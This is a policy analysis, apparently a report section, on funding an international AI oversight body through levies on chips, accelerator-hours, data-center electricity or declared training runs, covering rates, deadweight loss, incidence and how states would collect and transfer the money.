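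The state can keep at most $600 million a year for its general fund. It will refund anything above that to the operators in proportion to what each paid, after deducting administrative costs. Donnellan calculates that reaching the cap would take about 54.5 TWh a year, an average load of 6.23 gigawatts, and notes that the state budget relies on the full $600 million in both years. That amount, from a single US state, would exceed the lower illustrative budget.

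The commission told a Senate committee on October 20 that the tax should have raised about $100 million for July and August but had brought in about $26 million, according to *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026).

Lawmakers approved the tax only days before it took effect, gave the commission 60 days to write guidelines and put off the first payment until September. But that payment was supposed to cover everything owed since July 1, so the planned delay does not explain the missing $74 million.

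At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to about 2.4 TWh in two months. That is implausibly low for all of Virginia's data centers, because it would give the world's largest data-center hub less than 3% of the global total. Many operators had probably not yet paid. Utilities had only weeks to determine which customers met a new legal definition, and companies in shared buildings had to work out who owed what. The forecast may also have been too high, since 54.5 TWh is about 11% of the electricity that data centers worldwide used in 2025.

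An inspectorate that depended on a similar levy would have started with a quarter of its expected income, even though the tax used existing meters and an experienced collector. It would need a loan or a reserve for at least its first year. Virginia's tax may change, because a state study of the exemption and alternative sources of revenue is due in December 2026, in time for the 2027 legislative session.

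## A fee on declared training runs

A levy on chips, hours or electricity applies regardless of what the hardware is used for. A fee on declared training runs, close to what Faivre and Cen suggest for funding oversight, would charge developers for the particular jobs that inspectors have to examine. But there are only a few dozen very large runs a year, and the fee for each would depend on a number the developer calculates itself.

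### Estimating a run's FLOP

Developers usually estimate the size of a training run, because they have no meter that an outsider could trust. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilization is the average share of that speed it reaches. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds) at 40% utilization. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the estimate is:

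50,000 × 5,184,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run takes 72 million accelerator-hours. At $2 an hour it would cost $144 million.

The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six, which gives a rough total for many language models. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could ask for both estimates, since a large gap between them would suggest that the developer had left something out.

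The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough for deciding which models deserve attention but loose for a tax. At $10 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, a 30% error in the example would change the bill by about $3 million.

Officials also have to decide which computing counts as part of the run. The guidelines include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating private synthetic data, even data that the developer later discards. They leave out failed experiments, tests of the model, and the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one. They also leave out the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could lower its bill by publishing the data. These choices matter little while the total only decides whether a rule applies, but companies would contest all of them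 if the total also set a fee.

### Who already has to declare

The notice that the EU requires from AI developers is the closest thing to a tax return for a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing well in advance, they should estimate the total before the main run starts, according to the Commission's guidelines. The notice must give the FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method.

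Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

California and New York both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's total includes fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that both states put extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish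 a report covering matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and assessed risks, but not its training compute. A New York tax office would therefore learn that a run had passed 10²⁶ operations only after training ended, and would not learn by how much.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It starts far lower and adds a ceiling.

| Rule | Developers declare runs above | When | Ceiling |
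|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | None |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Before deployment | None |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10²² | Before the run starts | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training |

Post-training follows the main run and includes teaching a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The agency's Executive Council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues use the same 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds. They note that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, already exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling. The thresholds in the EU and the Sanders bill are ten times that ceiling, so under a halt of this kind almost no one would pay a fee based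 on either threshold.

### How many runs there are

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. The list stops in mid-2025, so its count is a minimum. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at a much less certain 1.5 × 10²⁶. The largest known run since then is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

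Many estimates of training compute are inferred from test scores because the developers disclosed too little. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A tax office relying on them could bill a developer $22 million when it owed $10 million, so it would have to work from developers' declarations.

Projections give a better idea of the yearly number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, or roughly 20 new ones in a year. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, up from 33 in mid-2025. That is an average of 20 to 78 new models a year, with a midpoint near 50.

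| Threshold | Runs a year | Flat fee for $500 million | Flat fee for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 20 | $25 million | $100 million |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | $10 million | $40 million |
| 10²³ | 324 | $1.5 million | $6.2 million |

The last row assumes that developers trained all 324 models that Epoch AI thought likely to be above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025 in a single year, which overstates the number of runs per year. Even so, the $1.5 million fee would be about 14 times the cost of a 10²³ FLOP run, which is about $112,000 at $2 an hour and 50% utilization.

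A fee on declared training runs would be heavy even for the largest runs. A $10 million fee on each of fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would raise $500 million, at a rate of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 7% of the cost of the run in the example, and funding the upper budget would take 28%. A levy of 0.14 cents per accelerator-hour would add only about $100,000 to the cost of the same run, a hundredth as much, because it would be spread over all 350 billion accelerator-hours available in a year. The fifty runs would use 3.6 billion of those hours, or about 1%.

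The number of runs could also rise quickly. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do over 225 runs of that size a month by the end of 2027. Such a site could cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP about every three hours. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or keep raising their thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

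### Four kinds of fee

Suppose that in one year developers declare 30 runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 of 10²⁶ and 5 of 5 × 10²⁶. The table shows what each would owe under different schedules. The mix is invented, but the total of 50 runs is right for a 10²⁵ threshold.

| Schedule | Run of 2 × 10²⁵ | Run of 10²⁶ | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $10m | $10m | $10m | $500m |
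| Fee per FLOP | $2.2m | $10.9m | $54.3m | $500m |
| Fee per FLOP above 10²⁵ | $1.2m | $11.0m | $59.8m | $500m |
| Rising schedule (rate doubles above 10²⁶) | $0.8m | $7.4m | $73.0m | $500m |
| Cost of checking the run | $0.5m | $1.4m | $2.8m | $50m |

With a flat fee, officials only have to count runs, and they need the FLOP total only to see which runs qualify. But the fee would equal 36% of the cost of the smallest runs in the table and 1.4% of the cost of the largest, which would favor the biggest developers.

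A fee per FLOP takes the same share, about 8%, from everyone. The rate would have to change every year, because training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If all runs grew at that pace, this year's rate would raise $2.5 billion next year.

A rising schedule puts more of the cost on the runs most likely to produce new and dangerous abilities. It also makes the budget depend on very few decisions. In the example, the five largest runs supply 73% of the revenue, and the oversight body would lose 15% of its income if one developer postponed its run.

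The table assumes that checking a run takes one, three or six staff-years, at $472,000 a year, twice what the IAEA spends per safeguards inspector. That comes to 105 staff-years, about three times the size of the European Commission's model evaluation unit, which had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The fee would still raise only a tenth of the lower budget, because most of an inspectorate's work, such as keeping a chip register and monitoring data centers, can't be attributed to any declared run. But a fee that matches the work would be the easiest to defend in an American court as a user fee, which the harbor tax did not qualify as.

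A threshold would also lead many developers to stop just short of it if the fee applied to the whole run. With a fee of $10 million per 10²⁶ FLOP and a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer would owe nothing for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but $10.1 million for one of 1.01 × 10²⁶. The extra 2% of computing costs about $2.8 million, much less than the fee it triggers. With a 30% margin of error, some developers could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

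Charging only for the excess removes the jump:

fee = rate × (FLOP − threshold)

If the fee applies only to compute above the 10²⁶ threshold, the developer of the 1.01 × 10²⁶ run pays $100,000 for the 10²⁴ above it. The commenter on *Data Taxation* suggested the same approach for parameters. The rate has to be slightly higher because part of every run is free. In the example, it is $12.2 million per 10²⁶ instead of $10.9 million. Developers also have a reason to split one run into two, since each run gets its own allowance.

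### Paying to be honest

A fee on declared training runs gives developers a reason to hide them, and inspectors need those declarations more than any other information. On financial grounds alone, a company would declare a run only if the fee is smaller than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Current penalties were not written with a large fee in mind. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, so a one-in-thirty chance of detection would make a $10 million fee worth paying. For smaller companies, Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum at €15 million (about $16.5 million) if that is higher. A startup with $100 million in turnover would therefore expect to save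 money by hiding the run unless its chance of being caught was above about 60%. New York's civil penalties stop at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so any company there would save money by hiding a run to avoid a $10 million fee, even if it was certain to be caught.

Companies have other reasons to obey the law, including their reputation and their access to chips. Still, a treaty that charged a fee for training runs would need a penalty proportional to the unpaid fee. If inspectors caught one hidden run in five, the penalty would have to be more than five times the fee, or over $50 million for a $10 million fee.

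Whether developers declare their runs also depends on what they get in return. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their products since 1992, and they don't hide new drugs from the regulator, because they cannot sell a drug without approval. Under the draft treaty, a developer would also need approval before starting any run above 10²² FLOP, so it would get permission in return for the fee. An EU notification brings mostly obligations, and a fee would be one more reason to avoid it.

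However, an agency that depends on approval fees earns more when it approves more large training runs. This is the wrong incentive for a body that may have to refuse some of them.

### Pooled evaluation fees

Developers could instead pay into a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for private bodies licensed to check whether AI systems meet safety criteria. Developers now largely choose their own evaluators and often pay them, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The paper compares this to the credit ratings market before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

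Under the proposal, legislators would compel companies to pay in advance into a fund that neither the companies nor the evaluators would help to govern. The fund's administrator would collect the money, choose the evaluator and pay it, and a public body would approve the fund's budget and fees. The arrangement is modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors and is funded by compulsory fees from the companies they audit. Fees would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families a company has, how much they have changed and how complex the assessment is, with a sliding scale based on company size.

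The payer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that met its technical and security standards. The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed each stage, and would not pay more for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the payers nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

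These rules would also work well for a treaty body, whose largest payers could otherwise pressure it over which inspectors to send. They do less about undeclared runs, because a developer can save money by hiding a model as long as the fee rises with the number of models.

An annual fee based on a company's total computing would avoid this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If those five split the lower budget in proportion to their use, OpenAI would pay about $142 million a year and SpaceXAI about $50 million, whether or not they declared a run. But this would in effect be a levy on accelerators, and only five companies would pay it.

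### Computing outside the declared run

Developers do not publish how much of their progress comes from larger training runs, post-training or computing at the time of use, so the best public evidence is how they divide their computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments instead of final training runs, and other labs show the same pattern. If OpenAI's research split was similar in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of its compute. The EU's counting rules would leave out most of the experiments.

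Experiments appear to matter a great deal to a model's ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked improvements that other companies had found by experimenting. One model is limited evidence, but it suggests that FLOP in the main run predicts ability less well than it used to.

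Post-training can change what a model does with relatively little compute. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an existing model, V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. At $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, the fee on the largest post-training run the draft treaty would allow would be $10,000. If a different company does the post-training, it may not have to declare anything under the EU's one-third rule.

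Reasoning models also do much more computing each time they answer a question. Epoch AI could not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, because the extra computing when the models run also raises their scores. A developer could make a model more capable by running it for longer, and that extra computing would not appear in a training declaration. A levy on accelerator-hours would cover it, along with experiments and post-training, without anyone having to decide where training ends.

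## Setting the rate, and what the levy costs the economy

Officials would set the rate by dividing the oversight body's budget by the size of whichever base the treaty used. The table gives the rate for each of the four bases. Electricity appears twice because a levy on every data center and a levy on AI-focused sites would differ in rate and in how well they fit the levy's purpose.

| Base | Who pays | Rate for $500 million | Rate for $2 billion | Measurability | Fit to AI |
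|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | About six large designers, or importers | $14 per H100-equivalent (0.13% of price) | $56 (0.51%) | Good for American designers, poor for Huawei | Good, though some chips do other work |
| Accelerator-hours available | Data-center operators | 0.14 cents an hour ($12.50 a year per H100-equivalent) | 0.57 cents ($50 a year) | Good once a chip register exists | Good, since it covers training, experiments and use |
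| Electricity, all data centers | Every data-center operator | 0.10 cents per kWh | 0.41 cents | Very good, because utilities already meter it | Poor |
| Electricity, AI-focused sites | Operators of those sites | 0.45 cents per kWh | 1.8 cents | Fair, because it needs extra meters | Fair |
| Declared training runs | Developers of about 50 runs a year | $10 million a run | $40 million | Poor, because developers estimate their own totals | Close to the inspectors' work, but narrow |

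A levy on chips or accelerator-hours looks better than the alternatives. Both bases are broad enough to fund the lower budget at a rate near 0.1% of what the payer spends, and inspectors need the chip register anyway. A fee on training runs reaches the developers that inspectors care about most, but raising the same budget that way would take about 7% of the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The electricity rates are probably too high, because they rely on 2025 consumption while the chip figures are for autumn 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips installed by the start of 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, today's 40 million H100-equivalents would draw about 27 gigawatts, or about 230 TWh a year if they ran nonstop. The rate on AI-focused electricity for the lower budget would then be about 0.2 cents per kWh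 instead of 0.45. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true rate is probably between the two.

### Exemptions and thresholds

Universities, small companies and hospitals will all ask not to pay. Each exemption shrinks the base, so everybody else has to pay more:

new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − exempt share)

The next table applies this to the annual fee of $12.50 per H100-equivalent. The first two shares are assumptions, because nobody publishes the actual figures.

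| Who would be exempt | Share of base lost | Revenue lost at the old rate | Fee the others would need to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and public laboratories | 2% (assumed) | $10 million | $12.76 |
| Medical, climate and other public-interest computing | 5% (assumed) | $25 million | $13.16 |
| Everyone except the five largest owners | 29% | $145 million | $17.61 |
| Everyone except OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | At least 75% | At least $375 million | At least $50 |

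The last row uses an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the three companies together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Legislators can therefore be generous to small users without losing much revenue, but a levy that charged only the best-known AI companies would need at least four times the rate to raise the same amount.

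A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which the treaty drafts start to require registration, would owe $200 a year. That may not cover the cost of billing it, so the smallest clusters should be exempt. With a higher threshold, the bill would jump once a cluster crossed it, as it would with a threshold for training runs. Charging only for the chips above the threshold would remove the jump in both cases. If the first 1,000 H100-equivalents were free for everyone, Google would save only $12,500, so nearly all the lost revenue would come from the small operators the allowance is meant to help. The law would have to count related companies as one, or large operators would split their chips among subsidiaries.

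Exempting public-interest computing is harder, because officials would have to know what the chips are being used for. Such an exemption also invites lobbying. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, an essay for an economics newsletter, expects exemption requests on behalf of medical AI, climate modeling and national security.

Refunds would work better than exemptions. The treaty could charge each member for every chip in its register, and a government that wanted to spare a hospital could pay the hospital's share itself. The oversight body would lose no money, and the hospital's chips would stay on the register. Keeping them registered matters more than collecting the levy on them, because a developer could otherwise use an exempt cluster for an undeclared training run.

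### The case against taxing inputs

Economists usually advise governments to tax what people consume rather than the inputs businesses use to make it. The formal argument for this is the production efficiency result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971.

Suppose a drug company can screen a compound with $100 of computing or $105 of laboratory work, so it chooses computing. A 10% tax on computing raises that price to $110, and the company switches to the laboratory. Screening now uses $105 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing from it. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without changing how the company screened compounds. Under the theorem's assumptions, a government that can freely tax final goods and tax away pure profits therefore has no reason to tax inputs.

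Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this result to compute, which they treat as reproducible capital, like factories or machines. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI takes over much of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Consumption taxes can then raise the money, and a compute tax is "only a secondary option", for use if governments cannot raise consumption taxes far enough. In their Brookings version for general readers, they liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

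In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, so little of it reaches human consumers and consumption taxes miss it. Governments then have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taxing more now leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year. On a $25,000 H100, that would be $1,000 a year, or 80 times the $12.50 needed to fund the lower illustrative budget.

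The rule against taxing inputs has exceptions even before the second stage, though the two described here have little to do with paying inspectors. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should start taxing AI once the technology makes office and professional workers consider switching to manual jobs. Korinek and Lockwood also cite work showing that taxes can steer companies toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them.

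Two features of an oversight levy weaken the case against it more directly. First, it would fund inspectors who might prevent harm. Korinek and Lockwood leave out this benefit because they analyze taxes only as a way to raise revenue and set aside the harms that AI might do, including the risk of human extinction. Second, the levy would cover a cost that the industry itself creates. Charging steel mills for their inspectors is different from taxing steel to fund the army, because without the charge somebody else pays part of the cost of making steel safely.

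### The deadweight loss at a low rate

In the drug company's case, the 10% tax changed the decision because computing was only 5% cheaper than laboratory work. At 0.125%, computing would cost $100.13 and the company would carry on as before. Only projects that were almost not worth doing would stop, and the economy would lose very little from each one. Economists approximate the total loss like this:

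deadweight loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × rate² × base

Elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1 and a base of $400 billion, close to a year's sales of accelerators, a levy of 0.125% raises $500 million. If buyers bear the levy, they buy 0.125% fewer chips, a reduction of $500 million. They valued the chips they no longer buy at up to 0.125% more than the price, and at 0.0625% more on average, so the loss is 0.0625% of $500 million, or about $0.3 million a year.

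At a rate of 20%, the loss is about $8 billion. The rate is 160 times higher, but the loss is 25,600 times higher because the formula squares the rate. Albrecht uses the same point to argue against taxing compute to pay for a universal basic income, which would need very high rates on a narrow base. Albrecht also quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money", which is enough for an inspectorate.

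Since the rate is the budget divided by the base, the formula can also be written without the rate:

deadweight loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × budget² ÷ base

For a given budget, halving the base doubles the economic loss. The next table compares the bases by the yearly spending each levy would fall on. It assumes an elasticity of 1 throughout, electricity at 8 cents per kWh, and fifty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $140 million each.

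| What the levy falls on | Yearly spending | Loss for $500 million | Loss for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $400 billion | $0.3 million | $5 million |
| Rental value of accelerator-hours | $350 billion | $0.4 million | $6 million |
| Electricity, all data centers | $39 billion | $3 million | $52 million |
| Electricity, AI-focused sites | $8.8 billion | $14 million | $227 million |
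| Declared training runs | $7 billion | $18 million | $286 million |

The estimated losses for electricity are probably too high, because power is a small part of what AI costs and operators would not cut back much if power became slightly more expensive. The estimate for training runs could be too low, because developers can respond to a fee by splitting runs or stopping short of a threshold.

At a rate of 0.14%, the levy is too small to justify most of the critics' complaints about slower growth. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that higher costs would discourage adoption, especially by smaller firms, in fields such as drug development and weather forecasting. But a small firm that spends $100,000 a year on computing would pay $140. ITIF also argues that AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, and that labor's share of income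 would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year for tax revenue to decline. These are arguments against taxing AI to replace payroll taxes or protect jobs, and this levy tries to do neither.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to treating computing as a vice, like smoking, that a tax should discourage. At these rates, the levy would discourage very little computing. With a price elasticity of 1, it would cut chip purchases by 0.125%, about half a day of growth at the industry's recent pace.

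Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center mainly object that a tax cannot both slow AI and raise steady revenue. They are right, so a government that wants an oversight levy has to choose revenue and should not present the levy to voters as a way to slow AI. They add that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. That is a good argument against relying on a tax on training runs, but a weaker one against taxing chips, because developers have so far used efficiency gains to do more computing.

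### What the formula leaves out

The $0.3 million estimate assumes that chips sell for roughly what they cost to make, but Nvidia's sell for much more. Nvidia's results show a gross margin of 74.8% in the latest quarter, so each $100 of sales costs the company about $25 to produce. At that margin, if the levy cut sales by $500 million, the economy would save about $125 million of production costs but lose chips worth $500 million to their buyers. The net loss would be about $375 million, which is more than a thousand times the $0.3 million estimate and three-quarters of the money raised.

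Even that would be less than 0.1% of spending on chips. But the same money might cost the economy less if it came from ordinary dues paid out of general taxes. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all US tax revenue from personal income would take a rate of about 31%. Each extra dollar a tax raises costs the economy roughly the elasticity times the existing rate. Assuming an elasticity of 0.25 for income, that is about 8 cents per dollar, or $39 million for the lower budget. The levy would cost less than dues if it didn't change the number of chips sold, and more if it did.

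Existing tax breaks strengthen the case for the levy. Korinek and Lockwood note that companies can sometimes deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, and also deduct the interest on the loans that paid for it. The effective tax on the investment can then fall below zero and become a subsidy. Where the tax code already leads companies to buy more computing than they otherwise would, a small levy offsets part of that subsidy.

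Charges can also stack. Albrecht gives the example of a 10% tariff on car parts, which can become a 30% tax on the finished car when parts cross the border several times. If a chip designer, a server maker, a cloud company, an AI developer and a software firm each paid 0.13% of their full price, the last customer would pay about 0.65% more. If the levy were charged only once, on the chip, and chips were half the cost of a cloud company's service, the service would become only 0.065% more expensive. This is a good reason to choose one base and keep to it.

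The formula adds up gains and losses without accounting for who gains and who loses. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that a few rich countries hold most advanced chips, while poorer countries have to rent them. If operators passed the levy on, a developing country that rented $10 million of computing a year would pay about $14,000 through its cloud bills, whatever its income. The UN scale that most treaty bodies use does adjust for income.

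Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI where people use it, so that the countries where it is used collect the revenue. That would help their treasuries, but if the levy goes straight to inspectors, it would only change which government sends the money. If the levy follows the location of the chips, the United States would account for about $360 million of the lower budget and China for about $50 million. Congress is more likely to object to the US share than cloud customers are to object to a 0.14% charge.

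### Who bears the levy when chips are scarce

The division of the levy between chip designers and their customers depends on which side can respond more easily. In a competitive market, the buyers' share is approximately:

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which chipmakers increase output when the price rises by 1%. With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the levy. If chipmakers cannot produce more chips at any price, the supply elasticity is zero and chipmakers bear the whole levy.

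Recent conditions have been closer to the second case. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025. That November, Nvidia's chief executive said "cloud GPUs are sold out", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

A waiting list complicates the textbook answer because it suggests that Nvidia charges less than some buyers would pay. If so, Nvidia could add $14 to the price of a chip and still sell every one, and buyers would bear the levy even though supply was fixed. Whoever bears the levy, the number of chips sold stays the same, so the large loss from Nvidia's margin does not arise. If Nvidia absorbed the whole levy, its gross margin would fall by about 0.13 percentage points, less than the 0.2 points it lost between its last two quarters.

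The industry can expand within months. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026) put data-center revenue at $89.0 billion for the quarter to July, and it rose 21% the next quarter. As supply catches up with demand, more of the levy will pass to cloud companies and then to their customers, and some buyers will decide not to buy.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest a way around this in a footnote. If chip producers earn more than they need to justify their investment, a government can tax the excess (economic rent) without discouraging production. A charge per chip works like a tax on rent only while supply is tight, whereas a tax on excess profits always does. But officials would have to separate rent from the normal reward for a risky investment, and companies can move profits between countries more easily than data centers. To raise $500 million a year, a charge per chip is more practical.

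### Objections that a low rate does not answer

Albrecht's problem of definition exists whether the levy is high or low. Sellers would have reason to relabel their chips if the law covered only those sold for AI, but a law covering every processor would include laptops and phones. Listing accelerators by model and charging for them regardless of use would avoid most of this, though officials would have to update the list as new chips were released. A low rate helps, because nobody would redesign a chip to save $14. A developer that wants to hide a training run has a stronger motive to keep its chips off the list, but it would have that motive even without a levy.

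Administrative costs do not fall when the rate does. If 1,000 operators each spent $50,000 a year on records and audits, compliance would cost $50 million, or 160 times the formula's deadweight loss. These costs favor a levy on a few chip designers, or an annual fee calculated from a register that operators have to keep anyway. They are also the best argument for exempting small clusters.

ITIF warns that a US tax would push investment to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts tax havens and creative transfers within multinational companies if governments do not cooperate. A fee of $12.50 a year is far too small to justify moving an H100, but companies could still shift sales on paper, and inspectors would lose sight of any chips that went to a country outside the agreement.

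The rate could also rise once a collection system exists. Washington raised its planned share of Nvidia's sales to China from 15% to 25% in about four months, and a legislature short of money might likewise raise a chip levy. Most of the critics' arguments would then apply in full. A treaty could reduce this risk by capping the rate. A 1% cap on $400 billion of chip sales would raise at most $4 billion a year, twice the upper illustrative budget, with a deadweight loss of about $20 million by the standard formula.

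## National collection and transfer to an international body

An oversight body has no tax office, so others have to collect a fee such as $12.50 a year per H100-equivalent and transfer it to the body. A treaty could arrange this in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who can withhold the money.

### Four ways to move the money

The treaty could oblige every member to charge the same levy and pass on the proceeds. A data-center operator in Texas would report its chips to the US tax authorities, which would calculate the bill, collect it, keep a share to cover their costs and send the rest to the international body. EU members handle customs duties this way. According to the European Commission's *Customs duties*, they keep 25% and transfer the remainder every month, with interest if they are late. If an operator failed to pay, the member would still owe the money unless it could show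 that it was not at fault for the loss.

Letting states keep 25% of a compute levy would be far too generous. To deliver $500 million, they would have to collect $667 million, which would raise the yearly fee to $16.67, and the United States would keep about $120 million for issuing a modest number of bills. The European Commission (2025) has proposed cutting the share that EU member states keep from 25% to 10%, because the current share keeps so much money out of the EU budget. At 10%, the compute levy's yearly fee would be $13.89.

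Alternatively, the oversight body could bill operators and collect the money directly. Each state would report how many chips every large operator on its territory holds, and the body would divide its budget by the world total to set a charge per chip. Oil companies pay for tanker spills in this way. The IOPC Funds (2025), which compensate the victims, charged £8 million for running costs and smaller claims on 1.445 billion tonnes of oil, or about half a penny a tonne. When a company falls behind on its payments, the rules of the IOPC Funds (2021) require the director to notify the state where the oil arrived and ask what should happen next. The state owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay. An oversight body with the same rules would depend on national courts to make an operator pay.

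A looser arrangement would let each state design its own tax, collect it and decide how much to hand over. States could not default because they would not have promised a sum. In France, airlines add a charge to each ticket, and the civil aviation authority passes the proceeds to a solidarity fund that the French Development Agency manages. Franczak and Abrar (2026) report in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* that the charge raised about €370 million in 2023, of which €210 million went to Unitaid. Nine other countries charge the levy, but France still supplies most of the money. If every country except the United States and China charged $12.50 per H100-equivalent, an AI body would receive about $90 million a year.

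Finally, the body could bill governments instead of companies, in proportion to each state's share of the world's registered chips. A state with 4% of the chips would owe $20 million of a $500 million budget and could pay it from any source. The government would hold the money until it chose to pay, and the usual penalty for long arrears is losing a vote. The UN bills its members in much the same way, and Franczak and Abrar put unpaid dues at about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025.

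Dues based on national income have one advantage over all of these except the voluntary tax: a state cannot lower its bill by leaving chips off the register. A levy of $12.50 a year on a $25,000 chip gives a state little incentive to hide a chip, but a state with a million undeclared chips would save $12.5 million a year and have one more reason to keep inspectors away from them.

### What US law allows

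The US Constitution requires Congress to appropriate any money before it leaves the Treasury. This applies to dues and to a levy that the tax authorities have already collected. Congress could pass a permanent appropriation along with the levy, so that the money moved every month without a new vote, but a later Congress could repeal it.

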